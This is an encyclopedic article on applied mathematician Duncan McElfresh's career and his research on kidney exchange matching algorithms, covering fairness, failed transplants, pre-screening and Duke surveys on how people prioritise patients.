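# Duncan McElfresh's career and research on kidney exchange and human values

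## McElfresh's career and how kidney exchange works

Duncan McElfresh is an applied mathematician who designs algorithms for allocating scarce resources and studies how people want such algorithms to behave. His doctoral research at the University of Maryland focused on kidney exchange, a programme in which patients swap living donors who are willing but often incompatible with them. During this time he also worked with a group at Duke University on how people decide who should get a kidney, and with Facebook on recruiting blood donors. He has since worked on AI software for Stanford's hospitals.

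### From physics to Stanford

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), McElfresh earned a bachelor's in engineering physics and a master's in applied physics from the Colorado School of Mines in 2013. His master's thesis was on how energy moves through an organic molecule. A US Department of Defense scholarship covered his tuition and included summer internships at defence agencies. From 2014 to 2016, he worked as an imagery scientist at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that interprets satellite and aerial images, where he built tools for analysing remote-sensing data.

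McElfresh was a research assistant at Maryland under the computer scientist John Dickerson from 2017 to 2021. He had probably enrolled by 2016, when he represented applied mathematics students in the graduate student government.

McElfresh received his PhD in applied mathematics in 2021. Both his CV and an undated biography from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford FSI's *Duncan McElfresh*, list that field. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, he thanks the applied mathematics programme, his "home" department, for letting its students work on nearly any topic they liked. People can easily take the degree for one in computer science because Dickerson belonged to that department, McElfresh's research assistantship was in computer science, and most of the resulting papers appeared at computer science conferences. The slides for a bioethics panel, McElfresh, Schnickel and colleagues'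 *OK Google* (2018), even list him under "Department of Computer Science".

In the summer of 2018, McElfresh was a visiting scholar at the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, where he worked with the Los Angeles homeless services authority on policies for allocating housing to homeless young people. A manuscript he wrote with Phebe Vayanos, Eric Rice and others seems to have come out of this project. It combines preference elicitation, which means asking people questions to learn what they value, with robust optimization, which means choosing the plan that does best in the worst case within a stated limit on what can go wrong. As of November 2022, the journal *Management Science* had rejected the manuscript and invited a new submission. McElfresh lists no resulting change in Los Angeles housing policy.

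McElfresh then worked in Facebook's Core Data Science group, as a contractor in 2018 and 2019 and as an intern in the summer of 2019. In 2020 and 2021 he also consulted for FinRegLab, a US research non-profit, on uses of machine learning in financial services. His CV has one line on that job and lists no publication from it.

McElfresh's dissertation, *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making* (2021), has three parts. The first is the most mathematical and covers uncertainty and fairness in kidney exchange. The second describes two projects with outside organizations. One was on screening potential transplants in advance, with the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a US non-profit that runs a kidney exchange. The other was the blood donation work with Facebook. The third part reports surveys on how people use and understand algorithms. Dickerson chaired the dissertation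 committee. Its other members were Vincent Conitzer of Duke, Ariel Procaccia, Michelle Mazurek, Neil Sehgal and Subramanian Raghavan, the dean's representative. Conitzer was also a co-author on the Duke studies, and McElfresh thanks the Duke group for including him in "the Moral AI family".

In 2021 McElfresh took two posts. One was at Abacus.AI, an AI company, where he worked on how to choose an algorithm for a new dataset, a problem most machine-learning engineers face. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalizability and Predictability of Recommender Systems*, tested 24 recommender algorithms, the kind that suggest films or products, on 85 datasets with 315 measures of performance. No algorithm was always best, and in the full comparison of 20 algorithms, even the one with the best average rank (2.3) came 14th in some settings. Yet simple properties of a dataset,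 such as the average number of ratings per item, correlated strongly with how well particular algorithms did on it. The group used these properties to train RecZilla, a model that predicts a suitable algorithm and settings from a new dataset's properties. The comparison puts neural networks at a disadvantage because they ran only with their default settings, while the other methods were tried with up to 100 sets each.

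A larger study followed on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns. Researchers had been arguing over whether neural networks or gradient-boosted trees handle such data better. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) trained more than half a million models, using 19 algorithms on 176 datasets, and concluded that the argument was overblown. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning one good method improved results more than choosing between the two families. Boosted trees did better on skewed and irregular data, and tended to do better on larger datasets. In these 2023 rankings, the best method overall was CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, but its average rank was only about fifth of 19 across the 98 datasets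 on which enough of the algorithms ran without trouble. TabPFN, then a new kind of neural network, came close behind while training on no more than 3,000 rows at a time.

The other post was a fellowship in health services research, held jointly at Stanford University and the Veterans Affairs health system in Palo Alto. According to Stanford FSI, he was also developing ways to govern and monitor algorithms already in use in health care, and his next known job was in a similar area. He is the first listed contributor to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an October article from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI about ChatEHR, software that lets clinicians use a language model to ask questions about a patient's record. He is also a co-author of Shah, Ambers and colleagues' *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026), which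 covers the same system. Dated February 2026, it is the latest public record of him at Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. Neither publication gives his job title, so his exact post is unconfirmed.

### Why patients need an exchange

Kidney failure can be treated with dialysis or a transplant. In dialysis, a machine usually filters the patient's blood for about 12 hours a week, for life. A transplant requires surgery and then lifelong medication. McElfresh cites five-year survival rates of 66% on dialysis and 90% after a transplant. Some of that gap must come from selection, since surgeons operate on patients fit enough for surgery, but most patients still want a transplant.

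There are far too few kidneys for transplant. According to McElfresh's figures, which date from 2021 or earlier, roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney and roughly 20,000 received one each year. Most donated kidneys come from people who have died. Living donors, who can manage with one kidney, provide the kidneys for 20 to 30% of US transplants and are usually relatives or friends of the patient.

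A willing relative often can't donate, though, because the donor's blood type has to suit the patient's and the patient's immune system has to tolerate the donor's tissue. Doctors judge tissue compatibility from a set of proteins called human leukocyte antigens (HLA). In their 2018 panel, McElfresh and colleagues said that roughly half of patients could take their own donor's kidney. Highly sensitized patients have the most trouble finding a match because their immune systems would reject kidneys from most donors, sometimes as a result of an earlier transplant or blood transfusion. Doctors measure sensitization on a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of donors a patient cannot accept. The US rules that McElfresh describes gave patients above 80 extra priority in kidney exchange. In 2018, about a fifth of the people on the US waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys were highly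 sensitized.

### Swaps, cycles and chains

Suppose a mother wants to give a kidney to her daughter and a wife wants to give one to her husband, but neither donor is compatible with her intended recipient. If the mother's kidney is compatible with the husband and the wife's with the daughter, the families can trade. Each patient and their donor form a patient-donor pair, and a pair that gives a kidney must also receive one. The panel roughly estimates that swaps between two pairs raise the share of patients with a usable donor from about half to about three quarters.

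The trade also works with more pairs. In a cycle, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Longer cycles allow more combinations, but they depend on every donor following through. If the wife gave her kidney to the daughter on Monday, and the mother fell ill or changed her mind on Tuesday, the husband would not get a kidney and his wife would have no spare kidney left to trade. No one can force the mother to donate, so exchanges usually carry out all the surgeries in a cycle at about the same time.

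Each pair in a cycle needs two operations, one for the donor and one for the patient, so a cycle of two pairs requires four operating rooms at once and a cycle of three requires six. Many transplant centres therefore limit cycles to three pairs. McElfresh cites theoretical work by the economist Alvin Roth and others in which longer cycles added few transplants.

Chains avoid much of the trouble. A chain begins with a non-directed donor, someone who gives a kidney without having a paired patient who needs one. That donor gives to the patient of some pair, the pair's own donor gives to the next patient, and so on. Every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one up. If a donor backs out, the patients further along don't get the kidneys they expected, but their own donors haven't given one up either, so a chain can stretch over months. Surgeons reported the first chain of this kind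 in 2009, with ten transplants over eight months.

Donors seem to back out rarely. In a study of the National Kidney Registry, one of the largest US exchanges, 5.6% of such chains broke for any reason, and an estimated 1.5% of donors reneged. Even so, some exchanges required simultaneous surgery for chains too. When McElfresh was writing, the UNOS programme and the Dutch and British national exchanges all limited chains to a length of four.

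### Choosing which transplants to carry out

An exchange with a few hundred pairs may have around 10,000 possible transplants, and most of them exclude one another, because each donor can give only one kidney and each patient needs only one. Someone has to choose. Computer scientists draw the problem as a graph, with a point for each pair and each non-directed donor, and an arrow, called an edge, for each potential transplant from one donor to one patient. Every edge *e* carries a weight *w*(*e*), a number that expresses how much the exchange values that transplant. The task is then to find a set of cycles and chains that

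- share no pair or donor with one another,
- contain no cycle longer than a limit *K* and no chain longer than a limit *L*, and
- have the largest possible total weight.

The obvious way to put this to a computer is to give each edge a variable *x*(*e*), equal to 1 if the transplant goes ahead and 0 if it does not, and to maximize the sum of *w*(*e*)·*x*(*e*). Two rules keep the answer sensible. At most one chosen edge may enter any patient-donor pair, so no patient gets two kidneys. And the number of chosen edges leaving a pair may not exceed the number entering it, so no pair gives without receiving. (A non-directed donor, who receives nothing, may simply give once.)

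With no limits on length, this is all one needs, and a computer can solve the problem efficiently. The problem is also easy when *K* is 2 and *L* is 1. Each possible swap is then a link between two pairs, each possible gift from a non-directed donor is a link between that donor and a pair, and the task is the standard one of choosing links that share no endpoint. For the limits in between, which are the ones hospitals need, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that stays fast on every case as the pool grows. One difficulty is the number of combinations. An example that McElfresh draws with seven pairs and one non-directed donor already has three cycles and 12 chains to choose from. In practice, good software still solves exchanges of realistic size in a fraction of a second.

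Setting the weights is less mathematical, and people can reasonably disagree about it. McElfresh and colleagues described the points that UNOS used in 2018. Every transplant started with 100 points and gained 200 for an exact tissue match, 125 for a highly sensitized patient, 150 for a patient who had once been an organ donor, 100 for a patient under 18, and 25 to 75 if the donor and patient lived near each other. Suppose a non-directed donor could either give to one highly sensitized patient who is an exact match, for 425 points, or start a chain of four ordinary transplants worth 100 points each. The algorithm would pick the single transplant, and three fewer people would get a kidney. People may see this as a flaw or as the policy working as intended, depending on how much they value a hard-to-match patient's rare chance at a transplant.

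The computer's matches are also only proposals. The exchange offers them to patients and their medical teams, who may decline, and a late test can show that a donor and patient are incompatible. If one transplant in a cycle falls through, none of the others in that cycle can go ahead, even if they were viable.

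## Matching algorithms for fairness and failed transplants

At Maryland, McElfresh worked on two weaknesses of the standard matching algorithm. It tends to pass over patients who are hard to match, and it ignores the chance that a planned transplant will fall through. He, Dickerson and others presented an algorithm for fairness in 2018 and one for failed transplants in 2019. In 2020 they added a method for choosing which potential transplants to check before matching. They tested all three only in simulations, using data from real exchanges.

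### What fairness costs

According to McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, the median wait for a kidney is three times as long for highly sensitized patients as for less sensitized ones. An exchange can give them priority, but the plan that serves them best may contain fewer transplants overall. The price of fairness measures this loss. If *U* is the total value of the best plan without any priority, and *F* is the total value of the plan that a fair rule selects, then

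price of fairness = (*U* − *F*) / *U*

The totals for the best plan and the fair plan both use the original weights, with no bonus for priority. If the best plan has 20 equally valuable transplants and the fair plan has 18, the price of fairness is 10%.

In 2014, Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had calculated that prioritizing hard-to-match patients reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%, in a standard mathematical model of kidney exchange. The model assumes a very large pool in which blood types occur at fixed rates and tissue incompatibility is random, so compatible partners are plentiful. Their version had no non-directed donors. Adding them could have increased the loss, because chains offer more ways to reach a hard-to-match patient while other patients miss out on transplants. McElfresh and Dickerson worked through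 every form that the best plan can take when the model includes chains. Only four forms involve any loss, and it never exceeds 2/33. With more than one non-directed donor for every eight pairs, the loss is zero.

The price of fairness is low because fairness and efficiency rarely conflict in this model. Even without chains, the best plan already includes every highly sensitized patient except those with blood type O whose donors have type AB. Real exchanges are much sparser. In the UNOS data that McElfresh used for his dissertation, most match runs (single rounds of matching) had at most one non-directed donor. The zero-price result would require more than 25 such donors in a pool of 200 pairs.

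In sparse pools, two fair rules from the 2014 work can lose much of the possible value. One accepts only plans that give highly sensitized patients at least a fraction α of the most value they could receive. For example, a non-directed donor might be able either to start a chain of *L* ordinary transplants or to give to the only highly sensitized patient the exchange can match, whose own donor matches nobody. Any α above zero then forces the exchange to choose the single transplant. This loses (*L* − 1)/*L* of the value, which is 75% for a chain of four and 95% for a chain of 20. In a similar conflict between cycles, the loss can be a third of the value under the usual limit of three pairs per cycle.

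The other rule multiplies the weight of every transplant to a highly sensitized patient by 1 + γ. If γ is large enough, this rule makes the same choice, and its worst-case price of fairness also approaches 100% as γ and the length limits grow. UNOS, which runs its exchange for the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), uses priority points that work in a similar way. *Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm To Incentivize Centers* (Stewart, Leishman and colleagues, 2013) already lists the bonus for highly sensitized patients. At its 2018 value, the bonus would let one such patient outrank a chain of two ordinary transplants but not a chain of three.

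McElfresh and Dickerson's hybrid rule puts a ceiling on the loss. Policymakers choose a threshold Δ. If *H* is the value that a plan gives to highly sensitized patients and *E* is the value it gives to everyone else, the plan's score is

- *H* + *E* − Δ if *E* is more than Δ above *H*,
- 2*H* if the two are within Δ of each other, and
- *H* + *E* + Δ if *H* is more than Δ above *E*.

The exchange picks the plan with the highest score. In the middle case only highly sensitized patients count, and the value for everyone else merely breaks ties. Here is an example with Δ = 2 and equally valuable transplants:

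| Plan | Highly sensitized patients | Other patients | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 8 | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| Compromise | 10 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Strict priority | 11 | 4 | 15 | 17 |

Strict priority would result in five fewer transplants. The hybrid rule selects the compromise, which helps two more highly sensitized patients but results in two fewer transplants overall. A plan's score differs from its plain total by at most Δ, so the winning plan can fall at most 2Δ short of the best total. This limits the price of fairness to 2Δ/*U*. Setting Δ to a tenth of *U* caps the loss at 20%.

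McElfresh and Dickerson compared the rules on 314 UNOS match runs from 2010 to 2016, varying each transplant's chance of success from 10% to 100%. With Δ at a tenth of *U*, the hybrid rule kept the pool's loss within its 20% limit. But when transplants were likely to fail, highly sensitized patients got nothing in the worst case. This can happen because the rule gives them no priority if every plan favours the other patients by more than Δ. With α at 0.1, the older rule always gave highly sensitized patients at least a tenth of what they could have had, but the pool's worst-case loss grew as success became less likely. Fair plans often need longer cycles and chains to reach these patients, and long ones are rarely completed when each transplant is risky. The older rule therefore guarantees a minimum for highly sensitized patients and the hybrid rule limits the pool's loss, but neither does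 both. The tests treated each match run separately, so they do not show how priority in one run affects patients over months or years.

### Planning for failed transplants

In some exchanges, most planned transplants fail. McElfresh cites a UNOS estimate that about 85% of its planned transplants fell through in the 2019 financial year. One response is to estimate each transplant's chance of success and choose the plan with the best average result. In *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018), McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson objected that these chances are extremely hard to estimate and that the choice of plan is very sensitive to them. Their robust method needs only one number, an uncertainty budget Γ, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result when up to Γ transplants fail.

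One failure stops a whole cycle, or a whole chain if it occurs at the first transplant. In the worst case, failures therefore stop the Γ most valuable cycles and chains, and the algorithm maximizes the value of the rest. This favours plans that spread transplants over many cycles and chains. An earlier robust method had to list every possible cycle and chain, so it was unworkable beyond a few dozen pairs and donors, while the new method solves realistic exchanges in seconds.

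McElfresh and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of one non-directed donor and five pairs. The exchange can arrange five transplants in a chain through all five pairs, or four transplants in two swaps, one between pairs 1 and 4 and one between pairs 2 and 5. If one transplant fails, the chain can drop to zero transplants, but one of the swaps still yields two. A budget of Γ = 1 therefore favours the swaps.

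The chain can produce more transplants on average. Suppose each transplant succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The first transplant in the chain then happens with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on. The chain averages 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590, or about 3.69 transplants. Each swap needs both of its transplants to succeed, so the two swaps average 2 × 2 × 0.81 = 3.24.

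| Transplants completed | Chain of five | Two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case with one failure | 0 | 2 |
| Worst case with two failures | 0 | 0 |
| Average at 90% success | 3.69 | 3.24 |
| Average at 90% success, if any failure cancels the whole chain | 2.95 | 3.24 |
| Average at 70% success | 1.94 | 1.96 |

The chain does not always have the better average. Some exchanges cancel a whole chain if any part of it fails, and under that policy the swaps do better on average. The swaps are also very slightly ahead if each transplant has only a 70% chance of succeeding.

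The worst case is an imperfect way to compare the plans too. With two failures, both plans can end with no transplants, so their worst cases are the same. The calculation also leaves out later match runs. If the non-directed donor's gift falls through, the five pairs are still in the pool, and both swaps may be possible in the next run. When McElfresh wrote his dissertation, UNOS held a match run every week, the British exchange every three months and the Canadian exchange every four months, so a failed plan could delay patients much longer in some countries than in others.

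In tests on UNOS and simulated exchanges, McElfresh and colleagues made one to five transplants in each plan fail, and repeated this 400 times per setting. The robust plans typically scored about 1% higher on average than the standard plans, and the spread of their results was 1 to 2% smaller. The worst outcome was almost always no transplants at all, so the robust plans seldom improved the worst case they were supposed to protect against.

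McElfresh and colleagues applied the same idea to the weights, since policymakers can misjudge a transplant's value or disagree about it. Γ limits the total difference between the true weights and the official ones. The robust plans had better worst-case results but lower median results. A similar budget could limit the total extra weight that an exchange gives to highly sensitized patients, which would make it easier to predict how much the exchange gives up by prioritizing them.

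McElfresh and his co-authors soon criticized their own approach. Bidkhori, Dickerson and colleagues (2020), in *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty*, call worst-case methods "often too conservative", because the worst case is often that every transplant fails. They make the same criticism of robust models that Margarida Carvalho and colleagues published in 2020. Their alternative returns to the average, but gives each transplant its own failure rate. If the *i*-th transplant in a chain has weight *w*ᵢ and fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chain's average value is

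*w*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *w*₂(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) + *w*₃(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) + …

For a cycle, it is the total weight multiplied by the chance that every transplant succeeds.

A risky transplant does more damage the earlier it comes in a chain. Suppose one transplant in the chain of five has a 0.5 chance of success instead of 0.9. The chain still averages 3.42 successful transplants if the risky one is last, which is more than the two swaps, but only 2.05 if it is first. A method that gave every transplant the same average chance of 0.82 would value both chains at 2.87.

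Earlier software could handle different failure rates only by listing every possible chain. The new formulation avoids this and takes about as long to run as a standard method. Bidkhori and colleagues tested it on 64 random exchanges modelled on UNOS data, with failure rates between 10% and 90%. It did better than both a method that ignored failures and one that assumed a 50% failure rate throughout. They also tried a compromise between the average and the worst case, which gives extra weight to the average of the worst half of outcomes. This clearly improved those outcomes but took longer to run.

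Both newer methods need a failure rate for every transplant. The robust method avoided using these rates because nobody knows them well. The newer methods would also probably give highly sensitized patients lower priority, since transplants to these patients are often riskier. An exchange that used them to reduce failures could therefore undo the priority its fairness rule gives these patients.

### Checking transplants before matching

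An exchange that adopted any of these algorithms would have to change how it matches patients, which often means changing policy or law. McElfresh, Sandholm and colleagues (2020) leave the matching algorithm unchanged in *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening*. Before matching, the exchange asks some patients' medical teams whether they would accept a particular donor. The algorithm excludes any transplant a team refuses, while those a team accepts are more likely to go ahead. Transplants the exchange didn't ask about remain eligible.

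Each check takes doctors' time, so the exchange has to choose which checks to make. Many would be useless. In the UNOS data, 72% of patients could not be part of any permitted cycle or chain, and the others had a median of only three donors who could be matched to them.

More checks can make the result worse, because the usual matching algorithm chooses by weight and ignores risk. Suppose it prefers a chain of four equally valuable transplants in which only the third is in doubt, with a 50% chance of going ahead. The chain averages three transplants. The only alternative is a cycle of three pairs that shares a pair with the chain, and each of its transplants has a 50% chance. If the exchange checks the doubtful transplant and the team refuses, the chain shrinks to two transplants, and the algorithm switches to the cycle, which averages only 0.375. If the team accepts, all four transplants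 in the chain go ahead. The check therefore lowers the average from 3 to about 2.19.

If the matching algorithm accounted for failure rates, extra checks could not lower the average, provided that failures are independent and checking does not make them more likely. Finding the best set of checks would still be difficult, because two checks can be worth more together than separately, and there are more than two million ways to choose up to five checks from 50 potential transplants.

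McElfresh and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The greedy method starts with no checks. It estimates how much each possible check would add by simulating the replies and running the matching algorithm on them, then adds the best check and repeats until it reaches the limit. The other shortcut is Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. It looks several checks ahead by sampling many combinations, spending more time on promising ones while still trying some it has sampled less. On 300 small random exchanges for which the researchers could compute the best answer, the greedy method always came within 2.8% of it.

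They then took real pools from 324 UNOS match runs between 2010 and 2019 and simulated refusals and failures under two sets of assumptions. In the simple version, teams refuse half of the donors they check, every accepted transplant goes ahead, and unchecked transplants have a 50% chance of going ahead. In the other version, which is closer to UNOS's experience, teams refuse about a third of donors, and transplants to highly sensitized patients are much riskier than others. The table gives the median change in expected matching value compared with making no checks, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

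| Method | Simple version | UNOS-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +64% (+47 to +100) | +47% (+2 to +344) |
| Tree search | +67% (+40 to +111) | +45% (+5 to +344) |
| Earlier method for choosing checks | +45% (+21 to +89) | +12% (−27 to +224) |
| Random checks | +10% (0 to +46) | 0% (−11 to +63) |
| No checks, but matching that accounts for failure | +9% (0 to +23) | 0% (−27 to +217) |

The greedy method did about as well as tree search, which had an hour of computing time per check in the main tests. McElfresh and colleagues say that around ten checks can raise the value of a match by more than 100%, but the median gains in this table are much smaller.

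The gains also depend on knowing how likely refusals and failures are. McElfresh argues that wrong estimates would at worst lead an exchange to waste its checks. The risk may be greater than that, since random checks lowered the value by 11% or more in a tenth of match runs in the UNOS-based version. Even with accurate estimates, the method may never recommend a check for a patient so ill that any transplant will probably fail. McElfresh and colleagues suggest using the same estimates for everyone to avoid this. They also expect that hospitals might answer strategically, which their model leaves out.

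### What UNOS adopted

In the abstract of his dissertation, McElfresh mentions "two real deployed algorithms", one of them for kidney exchange, and in a later chapter he says the project improved a system in use. But the chapter on pre-screening reports only simulations, and the 2020 paper recommends extensive modelling before any exchange uses the method. There seems to be no public record of UNOS adopting either the greedy method or tree search.

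UNOS already had a pre-screening tool before this research. *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)* (Leishman, Formica and colleagues, 2013) describes a "donor pre-select" tool that let transplant centres refuse donors in advance. By then the programme had moved from monthly to weekly match runs. It had also cut the maximum length of a chain segment from 20 transplants to four, because longer chains collapsed more easily. The OPTN later proposed adding a requirement to its policy to screen donors in advance for sensitized patients. According to the OPTN (2015), the matching algorithm in use was Sandholm's. "Deployed" may therefore refer to the existing UNOS system that McElfresh's group hoped to improve.

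*Impact of Pre-Screening on OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) examined how the tool worked in practice. Of 2,178 offers to patients in the exchange from 2015 to 2019, only 9.5% led to a transplant. Another 47% were refused, and 43.5% were accepted but fell through because of a refusal elsewhere in the exchange. When a centre had accepted the donor in advance, 11.4% of offers led to a transplant and 42% were refused, compared with 7.2% and 52.9% of offers without advance acceptance.

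Some of this difference may come from the patients and centres. Screening was compulsory for patients with a sensitization score of at least 90 and optional for the rest, so the two groups differed. All the offers also predate the 2020 paper, so they cannot show whether McElfresh's algorithm would choose better checks than the centres did.

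## Studies with Duke of how people choose who gets a kidney

McElfresh's matching algorithms need someone to decide how much each transplant is worth. A group at Duke University was studying how members of the public would decide. It included the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the researcher Lok Chan. McElfresh wrote two papers with them, one on whether AI can sway people's choices and one on what people mean when they decline to choose.

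### Turning public opinion into priorities

The group had already worked with Dickerson on a way to put public values into a matching algorithm. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which is based on online surveys from 2016 and 2017. McElfresh is not an author of the paper, though its topic and authors make it easy to credit to him by mistake.

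They first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often as something to consider, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, but the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Another 289 people then chose between eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairings. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The healthy young light drinker was chosen 94% of the time, and the old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission was chosen 6% of the time.

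The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. If patients *i* and *j* have scores *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the model predicts that a random respondent picks *i* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The top patient's score is 1, and a 70-year-old who is otherwise the same scores 0.07, so the predicted chance that a respondent picks the younger patient is about 93%.

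Freedman and colleagues used these scores only to break ties, because the survey never asked about trading one patient for several and a score like this does not mean that one young patient is worth 14 old ones. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the highest-scoring plan that reaches it. In simulations of five years of matching, it matched about 62% of pairs, the same as the standard algorithm, but it matched the top-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The change mainly affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the results barely changed.

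So the order of the patients, which comes from the survey answers, matters a great deal. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. McElfresh's two papers with the group each examined something that could distort such answers.

### Whether an AI assessment changes people's choices

Chan, Kenzie Doyle, McElfresh and others presented three experiments at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in 2020. According to McElfresh's dissertation, participants read a statement about their moral values that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants also chose one patient from each of several pairs, in which one patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependent children. The researchers measured how often they favoured life expectancy.

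In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read a statement that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and then made the same ten choices in a new order. Neither statement had a detectable effect. The researchers suspected that people had settled on a rule during the first ten choices, so in the second experiment, with 322 people, the statement came before any choices. The researchers also changed the wording, from caring a lot about one feature to caring more about it than the other. The third experiment, with 369 people, attributed some of the statements to "expert psychologists". The table shows the average share of choices that favoured life expectancy.

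| Statement | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | – | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | – | 42% |

Only the psychologists' statement about life expectancy had a clear effect (p < 0.001). The AI version narrowly missed significance in the second experiment (p = 0.056) and was not significant in the third (p = 0.15). Some people in the second experiment also had to say whether they agreed with the AI before choosing. This made no difference for life expectancy, but those who read that they favoured patients with dependents chose such patients slightly less often than people who had read nothing.

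The experiments are therefore weak evidence that AI assessments sway moral choices, and somewhat better evidence that expert assessments do. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since the AI had no such label. The researchers also excluded people who could not recall their statement or its source, which may have inflated the effects by keeping those who paid most attention. The reported figures also seem inconsistent, because with groups of about 65 and standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, a gap of 11 points should have been clearly significant, not borderline.

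### What a coin flip means

Surveys like the one behind the tie-breaking algorithm ask for strict preferences, so people must pick one patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They presented the paper at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

In their first study, participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". On every question, the same patient was more popular in both groups. The table shows the total votes for the more popular and less popular patients.

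| Way of counting | More popular | Less popular | Share for more popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, 275 flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, 275 flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

In the group that was forced to choose, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient. That share would have been about 77% if the people who wanted to flip a coin had split evenly, and about 89% if they had leaned the same way as everyone else. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the votes from people who would have flipped a coin must have gone to the more popular patient.

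The pattern is strongest on one question, where 35 of the 62 people chose to flip a coin and the rest split 22 to 5. In the forced group, the split was 54 to 6. A forced-choice survey would show near-consensus on this question, even though most people preferred to leave it to chance when they could.

These results count against dropping coin flips and against counting each one as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues report p < 0.01 for both, but their figures match a test that treats all 15 of a person's answers as independent, which overstates the certainty. The totals also don't show why people flip. Someone who sees a tiny difference between two patients may prefer to flip a coin, yet still lean towards the slightly better one when forced to choose.

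The researchers describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option, so forced-choice data would be biased against the heavier drinker. An algorithm that depends mainly on how patients rank, as the tie-breaking one does, could turn that slight preference into a consistent disadvantage.

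### Five models of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues turned five possible reasons for flipping a coin, drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics, into mathematical models. Each model assumes that a person attaches a utility *u* to giving a patient the kidney and has a threshold λ that affects how readily they flip. It scores every possible answer and assigns higher probabilities to higher-scoring answers.

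| Model | When people tend to flip | Score for choosing A over B | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients seem about equal | *u*(A) − *u*(B) | λ |
| Large difference | One patient seems much better | *u*(A) − *u*(B) | Twice the utility gap, minus λ |
| Both poor | Neither patient seems good enough | *u*(A) | λ |
| Both good | Both patients seem good | *u*(A) | Twice the lower utility, minus λ |
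| Dominance | Neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature, which may be negative | λ |

If choosing A scores *a*, choosing B scores *b* and flipping scores *f*, the probability of a flip is

eᶠ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶠ)

The probabilities of choosing A and B have the same form, with numerators eᵃ and eᵇ respectively. The formula allows for some randomness, so a person may answer the same question differently on another day.

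In the small-difference model, a utility gap of 0.5 in A's favour and a threshold of 1 give scores of 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 1 for flipping. Raising e to these powers gives about 1.65, 0.61 and 2.72, which add up to 4.97. Dividing each by that total gives a 33% chance of picking A, a 12% chance of picking B and a 55% chance of flipping. If the gap grows to 2, the chance of flipping falls to 27% and the chance of picking A rises to 72%.

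That model depends only on the gap between the patients' utilities, but the both-good model also depends on their general appeal. With the same threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.5, a person flips a coin 38% of the time when the utilities are 2 and 1.5, but 8% of the time when they are 0 and −0.5.

The models also cover people who must choose a patient. Someone who would have flipped a coin either reconsiders until they settle on a patient or picks one at random. In the worked example, a person who always reconsiders picks A 73% of the time, and one who always picks at random does so 60% of the time. For an individual, reconsidering corresponds to dropping the flips, and picking at random corresponds to splitting them between the patients.

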